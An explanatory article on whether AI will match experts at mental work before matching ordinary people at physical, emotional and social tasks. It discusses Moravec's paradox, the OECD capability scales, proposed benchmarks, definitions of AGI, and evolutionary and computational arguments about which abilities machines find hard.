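# Which comes first: expert-level thinking or human-level physical, emotional and social ability in AI

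## The question and the four abilities it compares

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often focus on when machines will match people, but a machine can match people at one task while failing badly at another. One long-running question is whether AI will reach the level of trained professionals at mental work before it reaches the level of ordinary people at handling the physical world, responding to emotion and dealing with others. A roboticist gave the best-known answer in 1988. Researchers still disagree, partly because they use different standards for "matching people".

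Two announcements from September 2026, nine days apart, make the question concrete. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that, under the equations describing how fluids move, a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. Mathematicians had not known for roughly 90 years whether this was possible, and the problem carries a prize of $1 million. An AI system inside the company produced the proof. It used a swarm of 10,000 agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) and took 88 hours, according to The Week's *Did AI really crack a math ‘Holy Grail’?* (2026). Two mathematicians say that the proof took over their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. The company also supplied a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics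 does not add up* reported that a team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a real solution.

On 17 September the robotics company Figure announced that it had tested its humanoid robot in 30 homes around San Francisco where the company had collected no data beforehand. The robot had to gather 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, fold towels, or make a bed. Under the rules described in Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), a towel passed if its four corners lay within an inch of one another, and the robot had three minutes for each towel. Partly finished chores earned no credit, and an attempt failed if a person stepped in for safety. The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви in *Подход Figure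 строится на предварительном обучении*. Figure reported these results itself, without independent peer review, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes.

One machine may have settled a question that defeated specialists for decades, while another fails nearly half the time at chores that most adults do without thinking. These results do not establish which milestone comes first, because they are judged by different standards. A proof counts even if thousands of agents fail for three days before one succeeds, whereas each failure at housework leaves a chore undone. One proof also does not show how often the same system fails on other problems, and mathematics is only a small part of professionals' intellectual work. Neither result involves comforting or persuading anyone, so the pair provides no evidence about emotional or social ability.

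### Four abilities, usually mixed

Expert cognitive performance means matching trained professionals at mental work that needs no body, such as mathematics, programming or legal analysis. One example is working out whether someone who sells a flat they once lived in owes tax on the gain. Embodied ability means using a robot body to perceive the physical world, move through it and handle objects. One example is carrying a full mug of tea upstairs past a sleeping dog.

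Emotional ability means recognising emotions, understanding them and responding appropriately, as when a friend says "I'm fine" in a flat voice and you have to decide whether to ask again. A system can have this ability without feeling anything. Social ability means acting well among people by keeping track of what each of them knows and wants, following norms, cooperating and negotiating. Organising a surprise party, for example, requires remembering who knows about it and who must not find out.

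Emotional and social ability overlap but are distinct, since a skilled negotiator may be bad at comforting people. Unlike embodied ability, both can often be used without a robot, because a good deal of comforting and negotiating happens in writing.

Jobs rarely call on only one ability. A nurse needs all four: judging whether a set of readings means that a patient is getting worse, turning that patient in bed without hurting them, noticing fear behind a complaint about the food, and getting a tired doctor and an anxious family to agree on a plan. A tax adviser mainly needs expert knowledge and enough social skill to draw the facts out of a client and argue with the tax office. Some clients are distressed, but most of the work does not require emotional ability.

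A count of completed tasks can mislead when a job mixes different abilities, as a trial in Shanghai shows. The Chinese manufacturer Agibot ran six humanoid robots in a convenience store for 24 hours. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robots Put On 24-Hour Shift At China Convenience Store* (2026) reports that they completed 1,730 tasks, including 683 greetings and 147 coffees. Four robots managed adequately, but the two that had to clean and restock did not. When the cleaning robot met a full bin in its path, it wandered out of the shop and could not find its way back. Greetings made up almost two-fifths of the total, though greeting customers is a very small part of social ability. The count therefore mixes the easiest part of social ability with the hardest part of physical ability.

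### Moravec's observation and Pinker's restatement

The idea that machines would master these abilities in a surprising order goes back to the 1980s, when Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky each stated a version of it. Moravec (1988) gave the best-known wording in *Mind Children*, observing that programmers could fairly easily get computers to match adults at checkers or on an intelligence test, but found it "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving about. The resulting maxim, known as Moravec's paradox, is that machines can easily do things people find hard, such as formal reasoning, but have difficulty with things people find easy, such as seeing and moving.

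Moravec's original sentence is narrower than the maxim. He was comparing test puzzles and a board game with the movements of an infant, so using the sentence to compare a lawyer's work with a plumber's stretches it.

In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". His examples of easy problems that are hard for machines were things a four-year-old can do: recognise a face, lift a pencil, cross a room, answer a question. He predicted that stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members were in danger of being replaced by machines, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades.

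Neither man said much about emotional or social skill. Pinker comes closest with his example of the receptionist, but he doesn't explain whether the job is safe because it requires moving around, talking or tact. Two abilities on his list have since progressed differently. Chatbots now routinely answer questions, but lifting a pencil in an unfamiliar room is still a research problem in robotics. Some articles still present Moravec's paradox as settled fact, including Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026), but Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested it.

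### An order, a gap and a cause

People who argue about the paradox tend to make three claims at once: that AI will reach one milestone (a stated level of performance on stated tasks, under stated conditions) before another, that a long time will pass between the two, and that reaching the earlier milestone will bring about the later one. Each of these can be true while the others are false.

An example from Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, shows that one ability can arrive before another without leading to it. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software could not outline each cat in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. The abilities arrived in the order the paradox predicts, about sixty years apart, but skill at multiplication did not lead to skill at finding cats. Neural networks do rely on fast arithmetic, but computers had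 it for decades before anyone had networks that could see well.

After writing programs that handled logic and algebra, many early AI researchers wrongly assumed that vision and common sense would soon follow. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. These researchers had seen which abilities came first, and from that they inferred why those came first and that the others would follow soon. The opposite mistake is to assume that a gap will persist because it has already lasted a long time. Narayanan notes that computer vision was a standard illustration of the paradox until object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013.

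A modern form of the causal claim is that AI that is good at expert mental work helps to produce capable robots. This claim has some support. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that several leading robot systems build on models that first learned from pictures and text, and Figure's previous system, Helix 02, started that way. But Figure trained the successor to Helix 02, the one in the 30 homes, from random starting values on recordings of human behaviour. One company's design choice hardly refutes the causal claim, but it does mean that progress in robots can come from a source other than progress in expert reasoning, so the claim needs evidence of its own.

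### The machinery in plain words

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers feed it an enormous quantity of writing, called training data, and adjust billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next word. The training data includes love letters, quarrels and advice columns as well as proofs and tax manuals, so it covers emotion and social life along with expert knowledge. But it gives the model no practice at physical tasks such as lifting objects.

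Scaling means training larger models with more computing power and more data. Language models could scale because the internet held a vast amount of human writing, but robots had no comparable record of human movement. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* (2026) gives this difference as the reason for Figure's approach. Figure is trying to build such a record from phone videos and wearable cameras. To test its value, the company trained two versions of its robot's software on the same examples of the three chores, but first trained one of them on the larger record. That version succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with about 9% for the other. By the company's numbers, data accounts for most of the robot's ability to do chores in an unfamiliar house.

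In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score, and learns to do more of what scored well. The French start-up Gobano uses it for a laundry robot. Popular Science reports that its engineers begin with demonstrations by people, let the software practise folding in a simulation, and then move the skill to the real machine. The method works best where a computer can check the score automatically, and researchers call such a score a verifiable reward. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won. Nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that way, and Narayanan suspects that this, more than anything about evolution or brains, may limit how good AI gets at law. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, often from verifiable rewards, to work through intermediate steps before it answers.

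A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A score means little without a human baseline, which is the result of a described group of people on the same test under comparable conditions. Gobano claims that its robot folded towels for 18 hours with 99.5% success. The same robot folded only 68% as many towels as a human worker would, so the task is nearly solved by success rate but not by speed. Folding a heap of white towels in an industrial laundry is also a much easier test than working in somebody's bedroom.

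The scoring rule alone can change a result substantially. Suppose a robot puts away any single toy correctly 96% of the time and its errors are independent. Its chance of clearing a room of 14 toys without a mistake is 0.96^14, or about 56%. The same robot would score 96% if each toy counted as an attempt, but only 56% if each room did. Reliability, the share of attempts that succeed, therefore needs separate treatment from whether a system can do a task at all.

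### Why the order matters

Many forecasts give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI with the breadth of human ability. Definitions differ on whether this includes physical ability. Suppose a forecaster expects expert cognitive performance in 2030 and human-level embodied ability in 2045. Her date for AGI may be 2030 if the definition covers only work done at a computer, but it cannot be earlier than 2045 if the definition covers everything people do, because AGI would then require both abilities. Two forecasters who agree about when every ability will arrive can therefore give AGI dates fifteen years apart because they define the term differently.

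The order also affects whose work changes first. Erdil expects software engineering and the abstract parts of research to be among the early cases, and the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to change later because it takes dexterity. He does not expect teachers and pharmacists to be protected in the same way, because although they work in person, their jobs make no great demands on movement or perception. That may be right for pharmacists, but teachers spend the day reading moods, keeping order and persuading reluctant people to try. A forecast that sorts jobs only by how much thinking and handling they involve leaves out these social skills.

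## How each milestone can be defined and measured

To predict which ability AI will match first, a forecaster has to decide which people it must match, on which tasks, how often, how quickly and cheaply, and with how much help. Any of these decisions can change whether the same machine counts as having reached a milestone.

### Choices in any definition

The comparison group may be adults of median skill, working professionals, or the best experts alive. The choice matters more for some abilities than for others. The median adult cannot draft a merger agreement, so a system that beats the median adult at it may still be useless to a law firm. But the median adult can carry a mug upstairs nearly as well as anyone, so the choice makes little difference for that task.

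The question compares AI with experts at thinking but with ordinary people at physical, emotional and social tasks. This higher bar makes it harder for thinking to come first. If AI drafts contracts as well as lawyers before a robot can tidy a bedroom as well as an ordinary adult, an easier test for the legal work can't explain the order. But if AI comforts people as well as an ordinary friend before it matches lawyers, the reason may partly be that a friend is easier to match than a lawyer. To find out, a tester would also have to compare the AI with a trained counsellor.

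Breadth is harder to settle. A tax lawyer is an expert in one field and an ordinary adult in most others, so a system that matched professionals in every field would have a range that no person has. The difficulty of the tasks also matters. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares a benchmark score to a high jumper's record. Hearing that she cleared 85% of her attempts tells you little unless you also know how high the bar was, but if you hear that she can clear two metres, you know she will fail at three.

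High reliability takes a lot of evidence to establish. A machine that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99^299) of completing 299 independent attempts without a failure. So a tester who wants to be 95% confident that a machine does better than 99% needs about 300 successes in a row. Five in a row are enough to be equally confident that it does better than 50%. People fail too, so a 99% requirement may be stricter than the comparison group could meet.

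Speed can determine whether an answer counts as correct, since a self-driving car that recognises a hazard too late has failed. In other work, speed and cost affect how useful a system is. A system that needs 10,000 agents to do a job may match a professional's work but not be a sensible replacement.

The last choice is how much help to allow. A robot that a person controls remotely shows what its hardware can do, but not whether its software could control it without help. Tools raise a similar problem for language models, which score better with a search engine and a calculator than without them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the whole system with its built-in tools and giving the human participants the same tools.

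### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has tried to rate all these abilities side by side. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, are nine scales of five levels each. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as keyword search. A system at level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

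The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* says that to be awarded a level, a system must "consistently and reliably" show most of what that level's description lists. The OECD does not specify what success rate this requires. Much of the evidence on language and vision comes from formal tests. Social interaction and creativity lack such tests, so the experts relied more on their own judgement.

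The rating for language depended on AI having to meet most of a level's requirements rather than all of them. The experts placed language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 because the models reasoned poorly, made up facts and could not learn as they went along. They rated the models at 3 because the models met most of the other requirements for that level. But the chapter on how the OECD built the scales has a stricter rule, under which AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level, and language models alone would not have met it.

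The ratings below are for the best systems as of November 2024. The example tasks come from the OECD's descriptions of the levels. Metacognition means judging what one knows and how well one is doing.

| Scale | Rating | Example at the rated level | Example at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Scoring essays | Describing videos automatically |
| Creativity | 3 | Winning a video game with an unexpected strategy | Writing an acclaimed international bestseller |
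| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Summarising information, programming | Doing scientific research, arguing legal cases |
| Vision | 3 | Recognising faces | Following fast-changing traffic in real time |
| Problem solving | 2 | Solving an engineering problem stated in technical terms | Finding and solving messy problems that span several fields |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Doing a customer's weekly shopping on a budget | Finding a vaguely described file and emailing it |
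| Social interaction | 2 | Recognising individuals | Learning new social norms |
| Manipulation | 2 | Putting toy blocks into a container | Helping a person dress |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Transporting medical supplies | Assisting a disabled person at home |

### Why a 2 on one scale is not a 2 on another

In the table, manipulation and problem solving are at 2 and vision is at 3, but these ratings cannot be used to test Moravec's paradox, because two abilities at the same level need not be equally far from the human standard. The OECD explains that its ratings cluster at 2 and 3 because the experts who built the scales put the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels and the remaining steps at the upper ones. A field close to human performance and a field far from it could therefore both end up in the middle.

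Nobody can match the levels of the metacognition scale to those of the robotic intelligence scale, as cooking shows. One example of level 1 on the metacognition scale is a robot that makes vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests, including getting the ingredients and doing all the cooking. A cooking robot that chooses ingredients according to what is available is an example of level 4 on the robotic intelligence scale. The two scales don't contradict each other, because cooking from a recipe takes little reflection and a great deal of robotics.

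The top levels also use different comparison groups, as the OECD acknowledges. Level 5 for creativity means matching world-class creators, while ordinary people's creativity is level 4. For vision, level 5 means ordinary human sight. For language, level 5 includes learning any language on the fly from little data, which no person can do.

The knowledge, learning and memory scale, whose levels are ordered by difficulty for AI, puts household tasks and support for elderly people at level 4, below scientific research and legal argument at level 5. Moravec's paradox would suggest the opposite order. However, the scale covers only the knowledge and learning these tasks require, so it leaves out manual skill, which may be the hardest part of housework.

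The nine ratings also draw on different machines. The OECD rated creativity 3 because of systems such as AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program, although language models typically scored 2. It rated problem solving 2 based on specialised programs that plan logistics or check software designs. OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both scored 2 for social interaction, although GPT-4o remembers conversations well but has no body, while AIBO has a body but can solve few social problems. The OECD's seven dimensions of social interaction include embodiment and emotional skill. A chatbot therefore loses marks for social ability because it cannot move, and a single rating combines physical, emotional and social ability, three of the abilities whose order is in question.

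The ratings are also old. The experts considered an early preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and judged it too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. Their ratings predate most other reasoning models and came almost two years before the Navier–Stokes announcement, so they are poor evidence about AI's ability to do expert cognitive work in 2026.

The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. The project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, announces a new measure of how exposed occupations are to AI but does not mention revised ratings. For that measure, the OECD (2026) calculated the gap between the nine capabilities and what each occupation requires. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support jobs are the closest match. Jobs that depend on judgement, understanding people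 and taking responsibility are the furthest away. Anyone building a single index of this kind has to decide how much a one-level gap in manipulation counts relative to a one-level gap in language, and the scales provide no way to work that out.

### Ranking AI within a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a measure that would mean the same thing for every ability. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight.

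For each faculty, testers would write a range of tasks and keep them private so that no system could have trained on the answers. An independent party would check the tasks and the results. The testers would give the system and a large representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the same tasks, instructions and tools. The system's score would be the percentage of those adults it outperformed. If it beat 95% of them at reasoning and 30% at social cognition, those two figures could be compared directly, unlike two OECD levels.

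So far this is only a proposal, which Burnell and colleagues illustrate with hypothetical systems. They say existing benchmarks have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also warn that a system can give very different results on repeated attempts at the same task, so a score needs a margin of error.

Their sample suits the three milestones with an ordinary-person bar better than the expert one. If a sample of 1,000 adults included two tax lawyers, a system could outperform 99% of the sample on tax law and still know less than either lawyer. The expert milestone therefore needs a separate group of professionals. Prunty and colleagues also tie difficulty to the population. They rate the demands that tasks make on 18 capabilities. Level 1 is a demand most adults could meet, and level 5 is one that only a small minority could. They set these levels partly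 by intuition, without first measuring how many people could meet each one.

In the DeepMind framework, social cognition has three parts: reading cues from faces, voices and body language; theory of mind (working out what others believe, want or feel); and social skills, including cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. Emotional ability is not a separate faculty. Working out what someone feels is part of theory of mind, while expressing emotion in a voice is part of generation. A single score for social cognition could therefore hide that a system negotiates well but comforts people badly.

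The framework barely covers physical ability. Motor control gets one line under generation, alongside writing, speaking and operating a computer. Burnell and colleagues mention that touch, smell and a sense of temperature would help a machine to cook or work in a factory, but they leave out the details because they consider it unclear how important these senses are for intelligent behaviour. The simplest scoring method they suggest combines the results of all the tasks within a faculty, so fluent writing could make up for an inability to pick up a cup. Prunty and colleagues go further and treat physical abilities as categories that do not apply to AI, which is wrong for a robot, though reasonable for a chatbot.

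### Whether AGI includes physical work

Definitions of AGI differ on the same issue. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, collects many of them. Two of these definitions can be met without a robot. One requires AI to equal or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, enough to automate almost all remote mental work. The other, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 scored 27% on this second definition and GPT-5 scored 57%.

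High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, may or may not require physical ability, depending on the definition. Sarma and colleagues describe it in one place as machines that outperform people at every task and in another as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Only the first definition necessarily includes physical work such as plumbing, because desk jobs might make up most professions.

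The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter is similarly ambiguous. If "most" means more than half of wages, AI could meet the definition without robots in an economy where 60% of wages pay for work at a computer, but not in one where the share is 40%.

The OECD takes both positions in one chapter. It describes AGI as generally meaning AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities, and doesn't mention physical ones. It then offers level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence, which would include dressing a person and finding things in an extremely cluttered room.

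Forecasters also differ over whether a date refers to the first working system, its widespread use or its effects on society. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains in American factories came two to four decades after they first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster because companies can deliver it over the internet. A company that has built one capable robot still has to manufacture more, so the choice of which stage to date could matter more for embodied ability than for the other three.

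### How a threshold can reverse the order

Two forecasters who agree on what the abilities are can still disagree about their order because they use different thresholds. Suppose AI is improving at legal analysis, household chores and comforting people. An attempt succeeds if judges who don't know who did the work rate it at least as good as the comparison person's usual work. The table uses invented numbers to show how many years after an arbitrary start AI succeeds in 50% or 99% of attempts.

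| Ability (invented numbers) | Median adult, 50% | Median adult, 99% | Expert, 50% | Expert, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis | 2 | 14 | 7 | 19 |
| Household chores | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| Comforting people | 4 | 24 | 6 | 26 |
| Order of arrival | law, comfort, chores | chores, law, comfort | comfort, law, chores | law, chores, comfort |

Each column has a different order. The original question sets the bar at an expert for law and a median adult for chores and comforting. With those bars, at 50% reliability, comforting arrives in year 4, law in year 7 and chores in year 9. At 99%, the order is reversed, with chores arriving in year 13, law in year 19 and comforting in year 24.

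The order changes because some abilities become reliable more slowly than others, so one that starts well ahead can still arrive last. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Getting from one to the other takes about 6.6 doublings, since 2^6.6 is roughly 99. In the example, the robot's odds of finishing a chore double every seven months, so it needs about four years. The odds for legal analysis double every 22 months, so it needs 12 years, and the odds for comforting double every three years, so it needs 20.

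### A specification for each milestone

A specification can avoid an arbitrary success rate by requiring the rate that the comparison group achieves. If the median adult completes 97 of 100 chores in strangers' homes, a robot should have to complete 97 as well. The same rule works for conversations, because even kind and sensible people sometimes respond badly.

The OECD notes that people tend to believe AI systems are socially responsive even when they are not. A person's report of feeling understood is therefore useful but not conclusive evidence of emotional and social ability, and independent raters should judge the same conversation. The human and the machine being compared should also use the same channel. Matching people over text does not show that a chatbot can match people in the same room, who can see a face and hear a voice.

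With those points in mind, one workable set of specifications is as follows.

| Milestone | Task set | Comparison group | Success rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert cognitive performance | New, unpublished assignments from ten professions, half of them in a client's own words | Practising professionals, each working in their own field | In every profession, reviewers accept the system's work at least as often as the median professional's | Same files, tools and deadline; no human help; costs no more than the professional |
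| Embodied ability | Whole chores, such as setting a table, unloading a dishwasher and making a bed | Adults who have never been in the test homes | The robot completes at least as many chores as the median adult | Homes new to the developer; no remote control; a time limit that nine in ten adults meet |
| Emotional ability | Conversations with people who are upset, including some who hide it | Adults without counselling training | The recipients and independent raters both find the response fitting at least as often as the median adult's | Same channel for both; recipients do not know which partner is a machine |
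| Social ability | Negotiations, joint projects and group decisions among people with different knowledge and aims | Adults who are strangers to the group | The system reaches its goal without breaking the group's norms at least as often as the median adult | Several meetings over some weeks; same channel for both; no coaching |

One system has to meet all the requirements in a row, so that a developer cannot combine the best results of several machines. The milestone's date is the day a system first passes under independent supervision, even if nobody can buy it yet. Testers should also report when each system passes 50% and 99%, using at least 300 attempts for the higher figure. If they give the emotional tasks to counsellors and the professional assignments to ordinary adults as well, they can check whether the order changes when the standards are equal.

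## Theories of which abilities machines find hard

Forecasts that AI will match experts at thinking before it matches ordinary people at housework usually depend on a theory about why some abilities are harder to build than others. The best-known theory is Moravec's evolutionary explanation of his own paradox. He wrote in *Mind Children* that the parts of the human brain that handle the senses and movement hold a billion years of experience of how to survive. Abstract thought, he guessed, is less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has therefore had a very long time to improve how animals see and move, and hardly any to improve how people do algebra. This has left us extremely good at seeing and bad at algebra, which is why seeing feels easier.

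In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) tried to show how bad people are at arithmetic. When a person does a sum, tens of billions of neurons that evolved for vision and movement process only one digit a second. If a surgeon could rewire them into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, the same brain would outperform early computers a millionfold. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other people.

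Moravec's argument matters when choosing which people to compare machines with. If he is right, even the best mathematician may be far from the limit of what is possible in mathematics, while an ordinary adult climbing stairs may be fairly close to the limit for that task. A machine could then find it easier to match the expert than the ordinary adult, even though expert level is harder for people to reach.

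### How much computing a brain needs

Moravec also had an explanation based on hardware. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions a second.

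From 1960 to 1990, most AI researchers used computers that ran about a million instructions a second, a thousandth of the speed needed to do a retina's work. That was enough for a simple logic program but not for anything like human vision.

A lack of computing power explains why machine vision came late better than it explains why robots still find housework hard. Erdil estimates that the brain's raw processing power is similar to that of an H100, a single AI chip. If this estimate is even roughly right, the robots that failed nearly half their chores in San Francisco lacked something other than computing power.

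### What fits in a genome

In an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil says he thinks AI is held back by learning methods that are worse than the brain's. He treats the brain as a neural network with about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them, called synapses. An artificial network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. If each synapse stores one byte, the brain holds 100 terabytes.

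Erdil gives the size of the human genome as 400 MB, which is too low. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to record because it can be any of four letters. That makes about 6 billion bits, or 750 MB. Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak (2019), in *Lost in translation*, also arrive at 6 billion bits, which they compare to the contents of an old compact disc.

Compression doesn't account for the lower figure. *Data compression for sequencing data* reports that storing each letter in two bits often saves more space than a general-purpose compressor, and that one of the strongest specialised programs shrinks a genome to about a fifth of its size. That would reduce a 3 GB file with one byte per letter to about 600 MB.

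Erdil also mentions that a human genome can be compressed to 4 MB. According to *SparkGC*, a program called DNAZip did this in 2009 with James Watson's genome. The program needed a reference genome for comparison, so the 4 MB mostly records how Watson's genome differs from other people's. The instructions for building a brain are largely in the DNA that everyone shares, so the 4 MB figure has little bearing on the argument.

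The corrected figure doesn't change Erdil's conclusion, because 100 terabytes is about 130,000 times 750 MB. Zador gets an even larger gap in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) by counting only which neurons connect to which. Identifying one target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing 100 trillion connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or roughly 460 terabytes.

Erdil infers that natural selection could not have encoded knowledge directly in the brain's connections, because the genome has room only for the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts. In his view, each person has to learn the rest.

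Zador accepts the arithmetic but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. A genome that can't specify every connection can still contain rules for making them, and a short rule can wire up a very large network. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt, before either has had time to learn. Some closely related species of deer mice dig quite different burrows, and a mouse raised by the other species still digs its own species' burrow, which its foster parents couldn't have taught it.

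Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small set of rules could encode a skill. They trained a network with about 600,000 connection strengths to recognise handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. They then trained a second network, 322 times smaller, to act as a genome by generating the first network's connection strengths. A network built from these generated strengths scored 94% before any training of its own, compared with 10% for guessing. When the compression was 1,038-fold, it scored 79%.

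The skill was narrow and did not help with pictures of clothing, which the network learned slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. The compression was also far milder than the brain would need, and the team used ordinary training methods instead of evolution. Still, the experiment shows that "the learner and not its knowledge" is too simple, because a genome can pass on some knowledge. The animal examples suggest that much of this knowledge concerns seeing, moving and staying alive.

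### A lifetime of training

Erdil next estimates how much computation a person's learning takes. Each synapse fires 1 to 100 times a second on average, and he counts each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation. With 10^14 synapses, that makes 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second. A person reaches the age of 30 after about 10^9 seconds, so the total by then is 10^23 to 10^25 operations.

The largest uncertainty is in how many operations per second are needed to match the brain's abilities. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating this number. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, which would put a lifetime's learning at 10^24 operations.

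According to Erdil, leading AI systems already use at least this much computation, and far more data than any person takes in. If they also learned as efficiently as people, they would be superhuman. Since they aren't, he concludes that the brain has better algorithms for at least some tasks. He doesn't think this is true of every task, because many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them.

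The argument's weak point is that it treats all kinds of data as the same when comparing them. Language models have read far more than any person, but a child learning to carry a cup has years of experience using her own hands, and robots lack that kind of data. The brain's advantage in physical skills might therefore come partly from better data.

The lifetime estimate also leaves out the knowledge people are born with. Zador suggests that training an artificial network has to replace both evolution and learning, since the network starts with nothing. If so, 10^23 to 10^25 operations may be too low for seeing and walking, which evolution has shaped for hundreds of millions of years. The estimate should be closer for tax law, because people are born knowing none of it. Innate knowledge therefore weakens Erdil's picture of the brain but strengthens his prediction that abstract work will come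 first.

Erdil expects the brain's best algorithms to serve skills that are old and that made a large difference to survival or reproduction. The skills must be old because natural selection is slow. Even among bacteria in a laboratory, a highly useful trait such as antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to spread. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but general reasoning is too recent.

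Erdil also has to assume that longer selection keeps producing better designs. If evolution had found the best possible way to see within a few million years, the rest of the time would have added nothing. One of his reasons for the assumption is that AI still performs poorly on some tasks, though he says this isn't decisive. The reasoning is close to circular, because the theory is supposed to explain AI's poor performance.

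### Do skills that vary widely come first?

Nobody can measure directly how much selection a skill has undergone, so Erdil proposes looking at how much people vary in it, since heavy selection should leave them much alike. We don't expect genetic differences to make one person's metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but he thinks they could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. He predicts that the larger the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, the earlier AI will automate the task. On this basis, and because training data is plentiful or can be produced, he expects AI to automate novel writing early, along with software engineering and research.

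Readers of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether physical skills vary so little. One pointed to Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players, whom hardly anyone could match with any amount of training. Another replied that gymnastics and basketball, unlike walking and running, aren't ancient skills. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. Giving an ordinary person 4.5 times as long to think would not help them beat the best chess players.

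The reply is clever but doesn't settle much. A ratio of finishing times can't be compared directly with a chance of winning at chess, and the champion runner has trained for years while the walker hasn't. Erdil's rule requires equal training, and he offers no measurements that meet this condition.

When people vary widely in a skill, "earlier" is also ambiguous, because a machine can match the median person long before it matches the best. By Moravec's account, chess programs played at an infant's level in 1956 and didn't reach the world champion's until 1997. In a skill where nearly everyone performs alike, a machine might pass the median adult and the best one within a short time. Erdil's rule may therefore help to predict when AI matches a median person, but the question here is about expert-level cognitive work, and the same wide variation could delay AI in reaching that level.

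### What the theory predicts for emotional and social skill

Moravec's best-known sentence from 1988 mentions only perception and mobility. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) credits him with a longer list of things machines find hard, including socialising and recognising emotions. Moravec did include social skill in his 1998 paper, which compares human abilities to a landscape that slowly floods as computers improve. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, chess is in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the highest peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within about fifty years.

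Two years later Moravec was more specific about the order. He thought robots able to do almost any simple chore might arrive by 2010, and robots able to model people's goals, beliefs and feelings would come two robot generations later. So far the order has been the reverse. Chatbots can talk fluently about why a friend might be upset, while robots still struggle to handle towels. Talking about feelings is only part of emotional ability, but Moravec expected even that part to come after chores.

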